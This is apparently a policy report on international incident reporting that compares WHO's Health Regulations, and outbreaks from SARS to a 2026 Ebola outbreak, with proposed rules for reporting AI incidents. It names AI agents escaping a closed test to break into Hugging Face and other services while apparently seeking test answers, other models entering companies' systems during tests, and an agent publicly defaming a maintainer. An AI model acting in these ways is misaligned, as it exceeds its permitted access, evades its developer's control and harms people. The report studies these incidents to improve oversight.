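Two incidents led to alerts. In the first, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. They reported the weakness, and the exposure ended within hours. In the second, an AI agent researched and publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution to a project.

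The researchers discarded three cases. One was a foiled ricin plot in India, in which nobody knew whether AI was involved. Another was a shooting in British Columbia by a user whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged but not reported to the police. The third was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, amid allegations of mass civilian casualties.

The military case shows a problem with the test itself. Gomez and colleagues don't propose exempting any field, yet they discarded this incident because it was military, while acknowledging that it would have been the most severe of the ten. Their paper is also unclear about the Grok images. In one passage, they say the severity test caught the images once the assessor had added the individual harms together. In another, they say that neither the images nor the psychological harm reached Level 4 in any category, and that both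 escalated because they crossed borders. If careful researchers can describe the same result in two ways, officials under pressure will probably disagree more often.

Gomez and colleagues also chose the incidents and applied the tests themselves, so their results show that the flowchart can produce sensible answers, but not that different people would reach the same ones. They leave exercises with policymakers and developers to later research. Researchers could easily adapt Haustein's survey for this by sending ten written incidents to fifty regulators and comparing the replies.

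### What current reporting rules miss

The tests also helped Gomez and colleagues identify three designs in existing law that could lead authorities to miss or misclassify incidents.

The most serious flaw in a reporting rule is requiring confirmed harm before an event must be reported. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The developer can see the theft but usually not the injury, so by the time anyone connects the two, it may be too late to prevent further harm.

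Rules can also fail by judging each incident separately. A single fake image or conversation that feeds a user's delusions may seem minor, but millions of them do great damage. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 has a working method for adding such cases together. Even the proposed flowchart can miss such patterns, because its time windows can close before investigators see a connection. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors identified the Russian campaign as one operation only months or years after some of its incidents. Three of its four incidents had produced no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems.

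The remaining weakness is legal language that is hard to apply quickly. The AI Act counts certain breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents, but an engineer who finds a fault cannot easily work out which laws apply and whether the fault has breached them. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable criteria to use instead.

Ongoing harm creates a further difficulty. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Since people use the chatbot in many countries, this harm will always pass the cross-border test, and governments would either be on permanent alert or learn to ignore it. The paper recommends setting a normal range and escalating when the rate rises above it, as financial regulators do with fraud. Annex 2 already contains a version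 of this idea, since it has officials compare the number of cases with the number expected for that place and time. Health agencies have spent decades counting illnesses to establish what is normal, but AI companies have only begun to publish comparable figures.

### The Hugging Face break-in under both systems

Suppose that the chart in Annex 2 covered harm to computer systems, and that an American official filled it in for the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

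The event was clearly unusual, but it is harder to decide whether it was serious. The agents opened only five customer datasets, which suggests that it was not. But Annex 2 also counts the potential for high impact, and agents that can escape from a closed test and break into a company could do much more harm. The risk of international spread is equally debatable. People in many countries use Hugging Face, and the agents had entered accounts on four other services, but Hugging Face had already stopped them on its own systems.

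The question about travel and trade needs the most adaptation. A fair equivalent is whether other governments might restrict the developer's products. The answer was less certain on 21 July than by the end of the month, when the European Commission was asking OpenAI for information. Annex 2 treats enquiries from foreign officials as a warning sign.

The official therefore has one definite yes and needs a second. An official inclined to report the event could easily find one, but an official who feared embarrassing an important American company could defend answering no to the other questions. Haustein's survey found the most disagreement over events of this kind.

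The deadlines would not have helped much either. The IHR allow three days, so if that period had started with OpenAI's alarm on 19 July, the government would have had until 22 July to notify. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July would have met that deadline, although its staff had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May. The agents also spent less than three days inside Hugging Face's systems.

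The first questions in the flowchart are easy to answer. AI caused the incident, no exemption applies, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents helped anyone make a weapon or stole a model's weights. The loss-of-control trigger is harder to apply. In their summary, Gomez and colleagues describe it as covering an AI system that has "evaded the control of its frontier developer", which the agents had plainly done. In the flowchart itself, the assessor asks whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down. From 11 to 13 July OpenAI could not have confirmed that ability, because it did not know where its agents were. After it had traced them, it probably could have. The same incident might therefore escalate immediately or continue to the next test, depending on the day and on which wording the assessor uses.

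If it continued, the assessor would look for related incidents. The forbidden internet access in late May happened in the same testing operation, but more than 30 days before the break-in, so it falls outside the window for incidents with a shared technical cause. The early July failure of an internal service falls inside that window. The break-ins by Anthropic's models might count as related through a shared setting, which has a 60-day window, or a shared behaviour, which has a 90-day window. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not yet settled when a single AI incident begins and ends, or whether repeated failures are one incident or several. Here the answer determines how much harm the assessor counts.

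Even so, the harm would probably not reach Level 4. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm from the Moltbook exposure at Level 2 or 3, and that database held far more sensitive material than the five datasets at Hugging Face. The Hugging Face incident might still escalate if it had harmed people in two countries. An assessor could count Australia as the second country by treating the agents' break-in at a government data portal there as related, if unauthorised entry counts as harm.

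Failing that, the near-miss test would probably produce an alert. Anthropic had similar incidents, so the weakness was not unique to OpenAI. But an assessor would discard the incident unless they believed that the agents had come close to causing severe harm, even though the agents were looking for test answers.

No organisation could have completed either assessment before 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

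## Acting on unofficial reports and asking states to confirm them

The decision chart in Annex 2 helps only if a government applies it and passes on the result. So Articles 8 to 11 of the 2005 International Health Regulations (IHR) also allow WHO to act on reports from newspapers, laboratories, charities and other governments, ask the state concerned to confirm them and, in some cases, warn other countries if that state refuses to cooperate. AI incidents also come to light through outsiders, but no international body has the right to ask a government about them.

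### How WHO hears of outbreaks

Article 5 requires WHO to gather information on possible outbreaks itself, and much of it comes from three systems. ProMED is an e-mail service that scientists founded in 1994. Its specialist moderators check and comment on reports from doctors, local newspapers and health ministries before sending them to subscribers. Canada's health department built the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) with WHO in the late 1990s. GPHIN searches news in several languages for signs of an outbreak, and analysts sort the results. WHO's own platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), brings many such feeds together. WHO said in February 2026 that a major update of EIOS uses AI and supports more than 110 countries.

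Unofficial sources have often reported outbreaks before governments did. Between July 1998 and August 2001 WHO verified 578 outbreaks, and GPHIN had picked up 56 per cent of them first. That count predates the duty to report unknown diseases, so governments may now report outbreaks first more often.

Most of the information the systems collect is irrelevant. In *IHR Operational Processes*, Hamblion gives average monthly figures for the WHO intelligence unit she led. Staff scanned 60,000 pieces of information and found about 1,000 relevant signals. They passed about 40 to WHO's emergency programme, which ended up with 35 new events, or one for every 1,700 items scanned. WHO posted about ten events a month on its Event Information Site, a secure website for National IHR Focal Points, and published about five as Disease Outbreak News. Between 10 and 50 people help write and clear each public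 notice.

A system that belongs to one government can also stop sending alerts. GPHIN did so in May 2019, after managers began to require senior approval for them, and resumed only the following year, after COVID-19 had appeared.

### From rumour to reply

Suppose a newspaper reports a dozen unexplained deaths in a mining town, and the country's government has said nothing to WHO. Article 9 lets WHO use the report, but WHO must first assess it by established epidemiological principles, for example by checking whether the deaths fit a known disease. It must then tell the government what it has heard and try to get confirmation "before taking any action". *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State* (Villarreal, 2022) compared the IHR with the European and African rules on sharing outbreak information and found no such step in the others. This step slows WHO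 down, but it keeps countries from closing borders over false rumours.

Other governments can be sources too. If a miner falls ill after flying home to a neighbouring country, that country should tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving the evidence, as far as practicable. The same applies to infected insects and contaminated goods that cross a border. WHO may therefore learn of an outbreak from a neighbouring country even if the government where it began tries to hide it.

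The rules protect informants poorly. WHO must share the information it receives with the states parties, and it may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". A doctor who contacts WHO against her ministry's wishes therefore depends on WHO deciding that confidentiality is justified in her case.

If the event might become a global emergency, Article 10 obliges WHO to ask the state to verify it, as WHO did with China in January 2020 over the pneumonia in Wuhan. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and supply whatever public health information is available. It must also provide the details that a notification would require. Because the 24-hour deadline covers only available information, a ministry has probably complied if it replies within a day to say that it is investigating and has no laboratory results yet.

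According to Hamblion, 66 per cent of the replies in 2022 arrived in 24 to 48 hours. The figure does not separate replies that met the deadline from those that came a day late, and it leaves out requests that states never answered.

A government that is unsure whether to notify WHO can instead consult it under Article 8, and WHO must keep what it learns as confidential as a notification. The expert committee that reviewed proposals to amend the IHR noted that states seldom invoke Article 8 explicitly (PAHO, 2023). But it knew of cases in which a state had considered using the article after answering yes to only one of the four questions in Annex 2.

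### When a state refuses help

When WHO learns of a possible global emergency, it must also offer to work with the state to assess how far the disease might spread, whether it might disrupt travel and trade, and whether the control measures are adequate. The offer may include sending international experts to support national officials at the site. The state may decline, but if the risk is large enough, WHO should then share what it knows with other states. WHO must still take the state's views into account and keep encouraging it to accept.

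Article 11 decides how far the information travels. WHO must send all states, in confidence, whatever they need to protect themselves. But it has to hold back what a government has told it through a notification or consultation, and what another country has reported about exported cases, unless the states concerned agree or one of four conditions applies:

- The Director-General has declared a global emergency.
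- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of people or goods calls for international control measures at once.

The restriction does not extend to newspaper reports and other unofficial sources. WHO is therefore freer to pass on a press report, once it has tried to verify it, than a ministry's notification. The difference makes sense because a government would tell WHO less if it expected WHO to broadcast everything it said. WHO must also consult the affected state before releasing information under this article. It may tell the public only if news of the event is already out and people need an authoritative account.

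### What WHO cannot do

WHO cannot fine a country or inspect it without its consent, so when a state ignores a verification request, WHO can only keep asking or share information with others.

Article 56 lets states take disputes with one another to mediation through WHO and then, if both agree, to arbitration. Villarreal found that no dispute over a failure to report had ever reached a court or tribunal. The one dispute that a state opened, under the older regulations, was about other countries' excessive restrictions. A state would also struggle to prove that another had notified WHO late, because the 24-hour deadline runs from when the other state's officials assessed the event, and only they know when that was.

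### What changed in 2024, and what states dropped

In January 2022 the United States proposed a much tougher version of these articles, which WHO (2022) put before the World Health Assembly. WHO would no longer have had to consult a government before acting on outside reports. The proposal would have given WHO 24 hours to request verification and offer help, and required it to share its information with other states immediately if the state had not accepted the offer within 48 hours. It would also have let WHO release information whenever WHO judged that other countries needed it to assess their own risk.

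The American text would also have required a state that turned down WHO's help to give its reasons, for WHO to pass on to other states. Governments would have had to make "reasonable efforts", within national law, to let experts briefly visit relevant sites, and would have had to explain any refusal. A compliance committee of six government experts from each WHO region would have met three times a year to investigate suspected breaches, but it could have gathered information inside a country only with that country's consent.

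The expert committee advised caution on most of the proposed changes to Articles 8 to 10. PAHO records that the committee thought WHO would still need accurate information from the government concerned, and that skipping verification could damage its relationship with that government and expose WHO to disinformation. The committee called the 48-hour limit unrealistic because officials often need approval from several levels of government. One proposal for Article 8 would have required states to consult WHO within 72 hours when they lacked the facts to complete Annex 2. The committee feared that states might tell WHO less if consultation were compulsory.

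It did suggest one compromise, in which WHO would still try to verify reports but would no longer have to do so "before taking any action", so that WHO could act first in an urgent case. States did not adopt the change.

Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows negotiations on behalf of developing countries, objected to the American proposal to let WHO release information. The text did not say who in WHO would decide, so the group argued that any official in a relevant office could make the decision, creating an accountability problem. The United States had offered a partial safeguard, an annual report to the Assembly that would include every case in which WHO shared unverified information.

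Very little of this survived in the text that WHO adopted. That text changed "may" to "should" in two provisions, so a state should consult WHO in a timely manner about uncertain events, and WHO should inform other states when a state refuses to collaborate over a grave risk. The duty to verify first remains. States also replaced the compliance committee with one that helps countries carry out the rules and has no power to punish them. The United States then rejected the amendments.

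The softer wording of Article 10 probably matters more than it appears to, because a Director-General can now say that the rules expect him to warn other countries about an uncooperative government. Previously the warning was at his discretion, and that government could blame him personally for it.

### Who would raise the alarm about AI

The nearest equivalents to ProMED are public databases of AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe three. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from the public, and the AI Incident Database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third, the AI Incidents Monitor, which tracks incidents through reputable news media.

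The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and "near harm", while the OECD's definition requires that harm has occurred. If an agent entered a company's network and left without damaging anything, the AI Incident Database could record it and the OECD's might not. The databases also sort incidents by different schemes, so researchers cannot simply add their totals. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely record them.

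A database of press reports can include only what is already public. A body that wanted earlier warning would need reports from the people who see incidents first.

Victims, such as Hugging Face in July 2026, are the most obvious unofficial sources. Ordinary users matter more when harm is spread thinly across many people, as with a chatbot that worsens delusions, because the developer may have no technical signal that anything is wrong.

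Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can see problems before a model is released. But the developer usually decides whether they get access, so evaluators have a reason to be careful about what they say. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, recommended "safe harbors" that legally protect good-faith testing, as well as protection for whistleblowers. Later that year, California's SB 53 gave some protection to employees who work on the gravest risks. An international body would need to go further than Article 9 and keep an informant's name secret by default, since the state it questions may regulate or rely on the informant's employer.

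Reporters have already played WHO's role in an AI incident. In 2026 Google confirmed, after a press report, that one of its Gemini models had entered companies' systems during a test. As under Article 9, an outsider heard about an incident and the party concerned then confirmed it. But neither the journalist nor other governments had a right to an answer, just as after the Hugging Face break-in. The press is also an unreliable source of warnings, because it relies on somebody being willing to talk, and a company can decline to comment indefinitely.

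### Asking a developer's home state

Suppose that an international AI body had existed when the Gemini report appeared. Its request to Washington could have followed Articles 6 and 10 closely, with questions such as these:

- Did the incident happen, and has the developer confirmed it to the government?
- When did it begin, and when did the developer find out?
- Which organisations did the model enter, in which countries, and does each of them know?
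- Has the developer stopped the model and cancelled any login details it used?
- What weakness let the model out of its test, and could other developers have the same one?
- Has the developer preserved its records?

Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need the technical history of an incident, such as an agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions, as well as the company's record of its safeguards and decisions. They add that the memory systems of current AI agents may not be good enough for this, especially when several agents work together. If a company has deleted its logs, nobody can use them to reconstruct what an agent did, whereas a doctor can often test a patient's blood again a week later.

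Governments would find a 24-hour deadline hard to meet under present law because companies usually have much longer to report incidents. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law requires companies to report to the US federal government, so a federal official asked about an incident on the first day might truthfully answer that the government knew nothing. A health ministry can send someone to the hospital, but a US official would have to ask the company and might not have the legal power to make it reply.

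WHO also knows which government to ask, because a cluster of deaths occurs in a particular country. In the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible, an AI equivalent of WHO would not have known where to send a verification request. A better first step would be to send the technical traces of the attack to every government that hosts a frontier developer and ask each to have its companies check their logs. The companies might resist because some logs contain customers' private data, but they could search the logs themselves and report only a match.

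If a home state refused to answer, the body could inform other governments, as Article 10 allows WHO to do. It would need its own evidence, but in AI most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and victims hold the rest. For example, an international body could have circulated Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, with the company's permission, whether or not the US government cooperated.

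## How long the alarm took in SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

A government has 24 hours to answer WHO about a rumour, but this is only one step between the first patient and a worldwide warning. In SARS, the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19, delays occurred at different steps. Four dates help to show where: when the first known patient fell ill, when local health workers suspected something unusual, when WHO heard of the outbreak, and when WHO raised a global alarm. Investigators usually reconstruct the first date months later, and it often moves back as they find earlier patients.

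### SARS, 2002–2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. In December, hospital staff in Heyuan, another city in the province, caught a severe pneumonia from a patient. On 2 January 2003 a team of experts went to Heyuan and concluded that a virus was probably responsible.

According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang's *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004), an expert report marked "top secret" reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January, but no official with clearance to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but many staff were away for the Lunar New Year. Chinese rules from 1996 made any outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it, so doctors who warned the public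 risked prosecution.

On 10 February WHO's Beijing office received an e-mail about a strange disease that had reportedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. The next day the health ministry told WHO of 305 cases and five deaths, and soon afterwards it said that the outbreak was coming under control. WHO had asked China twice in December about reports of unusual influenza, which Canada's GPHIN system had picked up, but had not learned of a new disease.

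On 21 February an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel. Other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, after hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong had fallen ill. SARS infected 8,098 people and killed 774. The old regulations did not oblige China to report it, because they listed only three diseases.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2013–2014

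According to WHO's reconstruction, a small boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou fell ill on 26 December 2013 and died two days later. An earlier study dated his illness to the beginning of December. On 24 January 2014 the head of the local health post told district officials about several rapid deaths after severe diarrhoea. Investigators found bacteria in patients' samples and concluded that the disease was probably cholera, which is common in the region. West Africa had almost no experience of Ebola, so few doctors there were looking for it.

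The virus spread for seven more weeks before Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified disease on 13 March. Samples went to France, where a laboratory found Ebola, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. By then the virus had reached the capital, Conakry.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic unprecedented on 31 March. WHO declared a global emergency on 8 August, when the affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually infected at least 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000.

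### COVID-19, 2019–2020

The joint study that WHO and China published in 2021 dates the first known COVID-19 case in Wuhan to 8 December 2019. The biologist Michael Worobey later argued that this patient's symptoms began on 16 December and that the first known patient was a seafood seller who fell ill on 11 December. On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, reported a cluster of unusual pneumonias to the district's disease control centre. That was 19 days after the first known patient fell ill by the joint study's dating, and 16 days by Worobey's.

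The city's health commission warned hospitals in internal notices on 30 December, and the notices leaked online within hours. ProMED circulated the news. On 31 December WHO's Beijing office found a statement about the cases on the commission's website.

WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 to verify the reports and asked again the next day. China replied on 3 January that 44 patients had pneumonia of unknown cause. The IHR require at least an acknowledgement within 24 hours, so China missed the deadline by about a day unless it sent an acknowledgement that neither side has made public.

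China's delays in sharing what it learned next probably mattered more. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but nobody published it until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the country faced its most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and the Director-General declared one on 30 January. By then there were 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China.

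### Where the time went

| | SARS | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known case to local suspicion | 47 days (16 November to 2 January) | 29 days (26 December to 24 January) | 19 days (8 to 27 December) |
| Local suspicion to WHO informed | 39 days (to 10 February) | 58 days (to 23 March) | 4 days (to 31 December) |
| WHO informed to global alarm | 30 days (to 12 March) | 138 days (to 8 August) | 30 days (to 30 January) |
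| Total | 116 days | 225 days | 53 days |
| Main causes of delay | Late detection, then provincial secrecy and national clearance | Wrong diagnosis, then WHO itself | Late detection, then national control of information and WHO's hesitation |

Local concealment and the need for national clearance caused the longest delays in SARS. In Guinea, doctors and officials suspected the wrong disease, and more than half of the total delay came after WHO knew the outbreak was Ebola. The alarm over COVID-19 was much faster than the other two. That speed would have been ample for Ebola, but COVID-19 still spread around the world because people could pass it on before they had symptoms.

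Some of the dates are debatable. For example, WHO could be counted as informed about Ebola from 13 March rather than 23 March, which would attribute ten days of the delay to WHO instead of Guinea.

### What the inquiries found

In 2015, an independent panel that reviewed WHO's handling of Ebola found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. Two larger inquiries reported on COVID-19 in May 2021 and disagreed about how much the rules were to blame.

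The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, credited Wuhan's doctors with spotting the cluster quickly. It blamed much of the later delay on the system itself, describing the IHR in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* as a conservative instrument that holds back rapid action. The Panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for a global emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. It also criticised governments that waited through February to see what would happen. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

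The IHR Review Committee, the expert group that had also criticised the weak authority of National IHR Focal Points, put more weight on how states apply the rules. According to the *World Disasters Report 2022* from the international Red Cross federation (IFRC), the Committee found that failures to comply, especially on preparedness, helped turn COVID-19 into a protracted emergency, and that states needed to recommit to notifying WHO and giving it enough information. It also found gaps in the text, which did not, for example, require states to share pathogen samples or genome sequences.

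Both explanations fit part of the record. A stricter deadline would not have helped Wuhan's doctors, who had already reported the cluster. It might have sped up the release of the virus's genome, but only if the rules had required China to share it.

China disputes criticism of its conduct. In an interim report in January 2021, the Panel said local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. A foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that China had been the first country to sound the alarm and had acted decisively on incomplete information. A Chinese government white paper of June 2020 says China informed WHO promptly and updated it regularly from 3 January 2020.

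WHO's account of 31 December also changed. Its first published timeline said that the Wuhan commission had reported the cases, which could be read to mean that it had told WHO. A fuller version in June 2020 made clear that WHO staff had found the commission's statement online. The statement was public, as China can fairly point out, but a local notice on a website is different from a notification by the Focal Point, and WHO had to ask twice before it received an answer.

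### How quickly outbreaks usually come to light

The three outbreaks are famous because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how long the alarm usually takes. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) examined several hundred outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009, and estimated when each one began, when it was discovered and when the public first heard of it. The median time from start to discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 days in 2009, and the median time from start to public communication fell from 40 days to 19. The gains began before the 2005 regulations took effect, so the new rules cannot explain all of them. Better laboratories, mobile phones and the internet probably helped too.

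WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, according to The National's account of a 2026 report by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body. Some of that increase could come from more emergencies occurring, not only from better detection. The Board suggests that faster detection may have reduced the share of outbreaks that grow into large epidemics, though those that do grow have been very damaging.

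In 2021 the former American health official Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed a standard called 7-1-7 for individual outbreaks. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the public health authorities and begin investigating within one day, and complete early response actions within another seven days. These actions include confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting measures to control the disease.

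Bochner and colleagues (2023) tested the standard on 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials detected 54 per cent of the events in time, notified 71 per cent in time, and completed the early response in time for 49 per cent. Only 27 per cent met all three targets. The countries had volunteered, and the study covered only events for which officials could find records, so the results may overstate how well the countries performed.

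The "1" in 7-1-7 is the day allowed for reporting an outbreak to a country's own health authorities, not for the government to notify WHO. The standard also counts from the start of the outbreak, so unlike the IHR deadline it includes the weeks before anyone recognises the disease.

No health system finds every case. Villarreal argues that under-reporting has medical causes that rules cannot remove, as well as political ones, such as the wish to avoid looking incompetent and the fear of how other states will respond. European delegates were already discussing that fear when they agreed in Dresden in 1893 on the first binding duty to report outbreaks.

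### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

South Africa tested that fear in November 2021. Its laboratories routinely sequenced coronavirus samples, and scientists there and in Botswana found a variant with unusually many mutations. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

On the evening of 25 November, Britain announced that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The European Union and the United States soon followed with restrictions, which in the American case covered eight countries. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these governments were punishing the country for detecting variants quickly. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the sequencing, warned that the loss of flights was also delaying the chemicals his laboratories needed to track the variant.

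Dutch health authorities found Omicron in samples they had taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. The travel bans therefore applied to the countries that had looked hardest for it, while travellers from other places with undetected cases continued to fly. The United States lifted its restrictions on 31 December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

Governments could defend closing their borders because nobody yet knew how severe the Omicron variant was, and even a delay of a week or two would have given them time to offer more booster vaccinations. But WHO had advised against blanket bans, and under the IHR, states that go further than its advice should give scientific reasons. The rules provide no compensation for a country that loses tourists because it reported promptly. Many Focal Points had already worried about tourism or trade before the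 pandemic, and the border closures gave the others reason to worry too.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The most recent failure had little to do with fear of trade losses. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease in Ituri, a north-eastern province where armed groups operate. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire virus that caused most of Congo's earlier outbreaks. Bundibugyo has no approved vaccine or treatment. By 10 August the government had confirmed 4,200 cases, including more than 1,900 deaths (Same Bagalwa and Banchereau 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*).

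Officials in the region began to worry in mid-April, according to Michigan Public (2026), and sent samples from people who had died to the laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital. Staff tested the first samples on 30 April with GeneXpert, a machine that automatically detects particular pieces of viral genetic material. The results were negative because they used the test for Zaire virus. More samples tested negative a couple of weeks later.

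The laboratory's staff set the samples aside after a negative result, To Vima reports, when they should have looked for other causes of the deaths. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads Congo's national biomedical research institute, said that the Bunia laboratory should have kept searching and sent the samples to his laboratory in Kinshasa. "Our surveillance system didn't work," he said in Michigan Public's *WHO chief concerned over 'scale and speed' of Ebola outbreak* (2026). Some samples did reach Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away, but two Congolese officials quoted in Dawn's *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected in Congo* said that they had not been properly stored or shipped.

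On 5 May, WHO heard of an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May, and the Kinshasa laboratory identified the virus by 15 May. The Director-General declared a global emergency on 16 May, eleven days after the first alert. According to Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026), it was the first time a WHO chief had declared one before consulting the experts. WHO (2026) then still listed following up with the Congolese and Ugandan Focal Points about "the official IHR notification" among its current tasks, which suggests that the formal notification was incomplete.

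The same notice from WHO describes a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. The outbreak went undetected for far longer than that, because it began well before the first known patient, a health worker, fell ill.

allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* quotes a Congolese Red Cross report that a series of deaths had been frightening people around Mongbwalu since 30 March. The US CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) worked backwards from the number of deaths and found that the virus could plausibly have jumped from an animal to a person in mid to late February. WHO's regional director for Africa said in August that genetic sequencing also pointed to February and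 that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid, according to Same Bagalwa and Banchereau.

Field investigators put the start of the outbreak even earlier. Tasamba (2026), in *Study suggests Congo's Ebola outbreak began months before detection*, describes a report in the journal Science based on interviews with about 100 people around Mongbwalu, including survivors, coffin makers and cemetery guards. The team looked for households in which at least two people had died within 21 days with Ebola-like symptoms. They also checked doctors' notes, photographs, WhatsApp messages and funeral biographies. They counted more than 500 suspected cases between mid-January and 15 May. One chain of infection began with a 50-year-old woman who died on 25 January after vomiting blood.

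Some of the 500 may have died of something else, since there are no samples from those patients. But a separate genetic study, described in the Estonian broadcaster's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*, also put the first infections at least four months before the declaration. It used only 21 genomes, and the researchers said they needed more to date the start precisely. If the woman who died on 25 January had Ebola, at least 100 days passed before WHO received its first alert, and the declaration came only 11 days after that.

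Coffin makers and relatives in Mongbwalu saw the pattern of deaths before any official did, but the information did not reach a laboratory that could identify the virus. None of these accounts describes a government hiding the outbreak.

Several lessons from these outbreaks would also apply to a chemical leak or a faulty AI system. A reporting deadline should come with a record of when the trouble began and when somebody first noticed it, because a deadline counted from the official assessment misses the longest delays. When a test for the expected cause comes back negative, staff should have to refer the unexplained event to someone with better tools, without needing a senior official's permission. Whoever receives the report must be ready to act on it, or the time saved by early reporting is wasted, as in West Africa. Governments should agree beforehand how they will treat a country that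 reports early, because they are unlikely to be generous once they are frightened.

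## How a global health emergency is declared, and what a declaration does

The International Health Regulations (IHR) set no deadline for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and they leave the decision to WHO's Director-General. In West Africa in 2014, the declaration came 138 days after WHO announced the Ebola outbreak. In Congo in 2026, it came within two days of a laboratory identifying the Ebola virus, though the outbreak had already been spreading for months.

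### Who decides and who advises

Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes a PHEIC is occurring first consults the government of the affected country. If the government agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations to issue. If the government and the Director-General cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether there is an emergency. The government may argue its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting, and the Director-General can declare an emergency over the government's objections.

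Before deciding, the Director-General must consider what the affected state has reported, the Annex 2 decision chart, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risk that the event will harm human health, spread internationally or interfere with international traffic. The traffic criterion is awkward because a declaration can itself lead governments to close their borders.

The Director-General assembles a new Emergency Committee for each event from a roster of experts. Every state can ask for one expert to join the roster, but the Director-General chooses the committee's members, considering expertise and fair regional balance. The members should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The Director-General also sets the agenda and may add technical advisers. The committee elects its own chair and writes a short report.

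Articles 48 and 49 contain no voting rule, so the committee may send the Director-General a divided opinion. He makes the final decision and must then tell all states what he decided, who sat on the committee and what it advised.

The Director-General makes the final decision, so governments that want or fear a declaration have one person to persuade. Directors-General have nearly always followed the committee's advice. The exception was in July 2022, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has led WHO since 2017, declared an emergency over the spread of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. He said that nine members of the committee had opposed a declaration and six had supported one.

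### How recommendations begin and end

Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. Under Article 18, these may range from advising no specific measures to measures as strict as refusing entry to people who are or may be infected. Article 17 requires the Director-General to consider the views of the states directly concerned, the committee's advice, the evidence, and whether a less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. The 2024 amendments added the availability of medicines, vaccines and other health products, since recommending a test is of little use if most countries cannot buy it.

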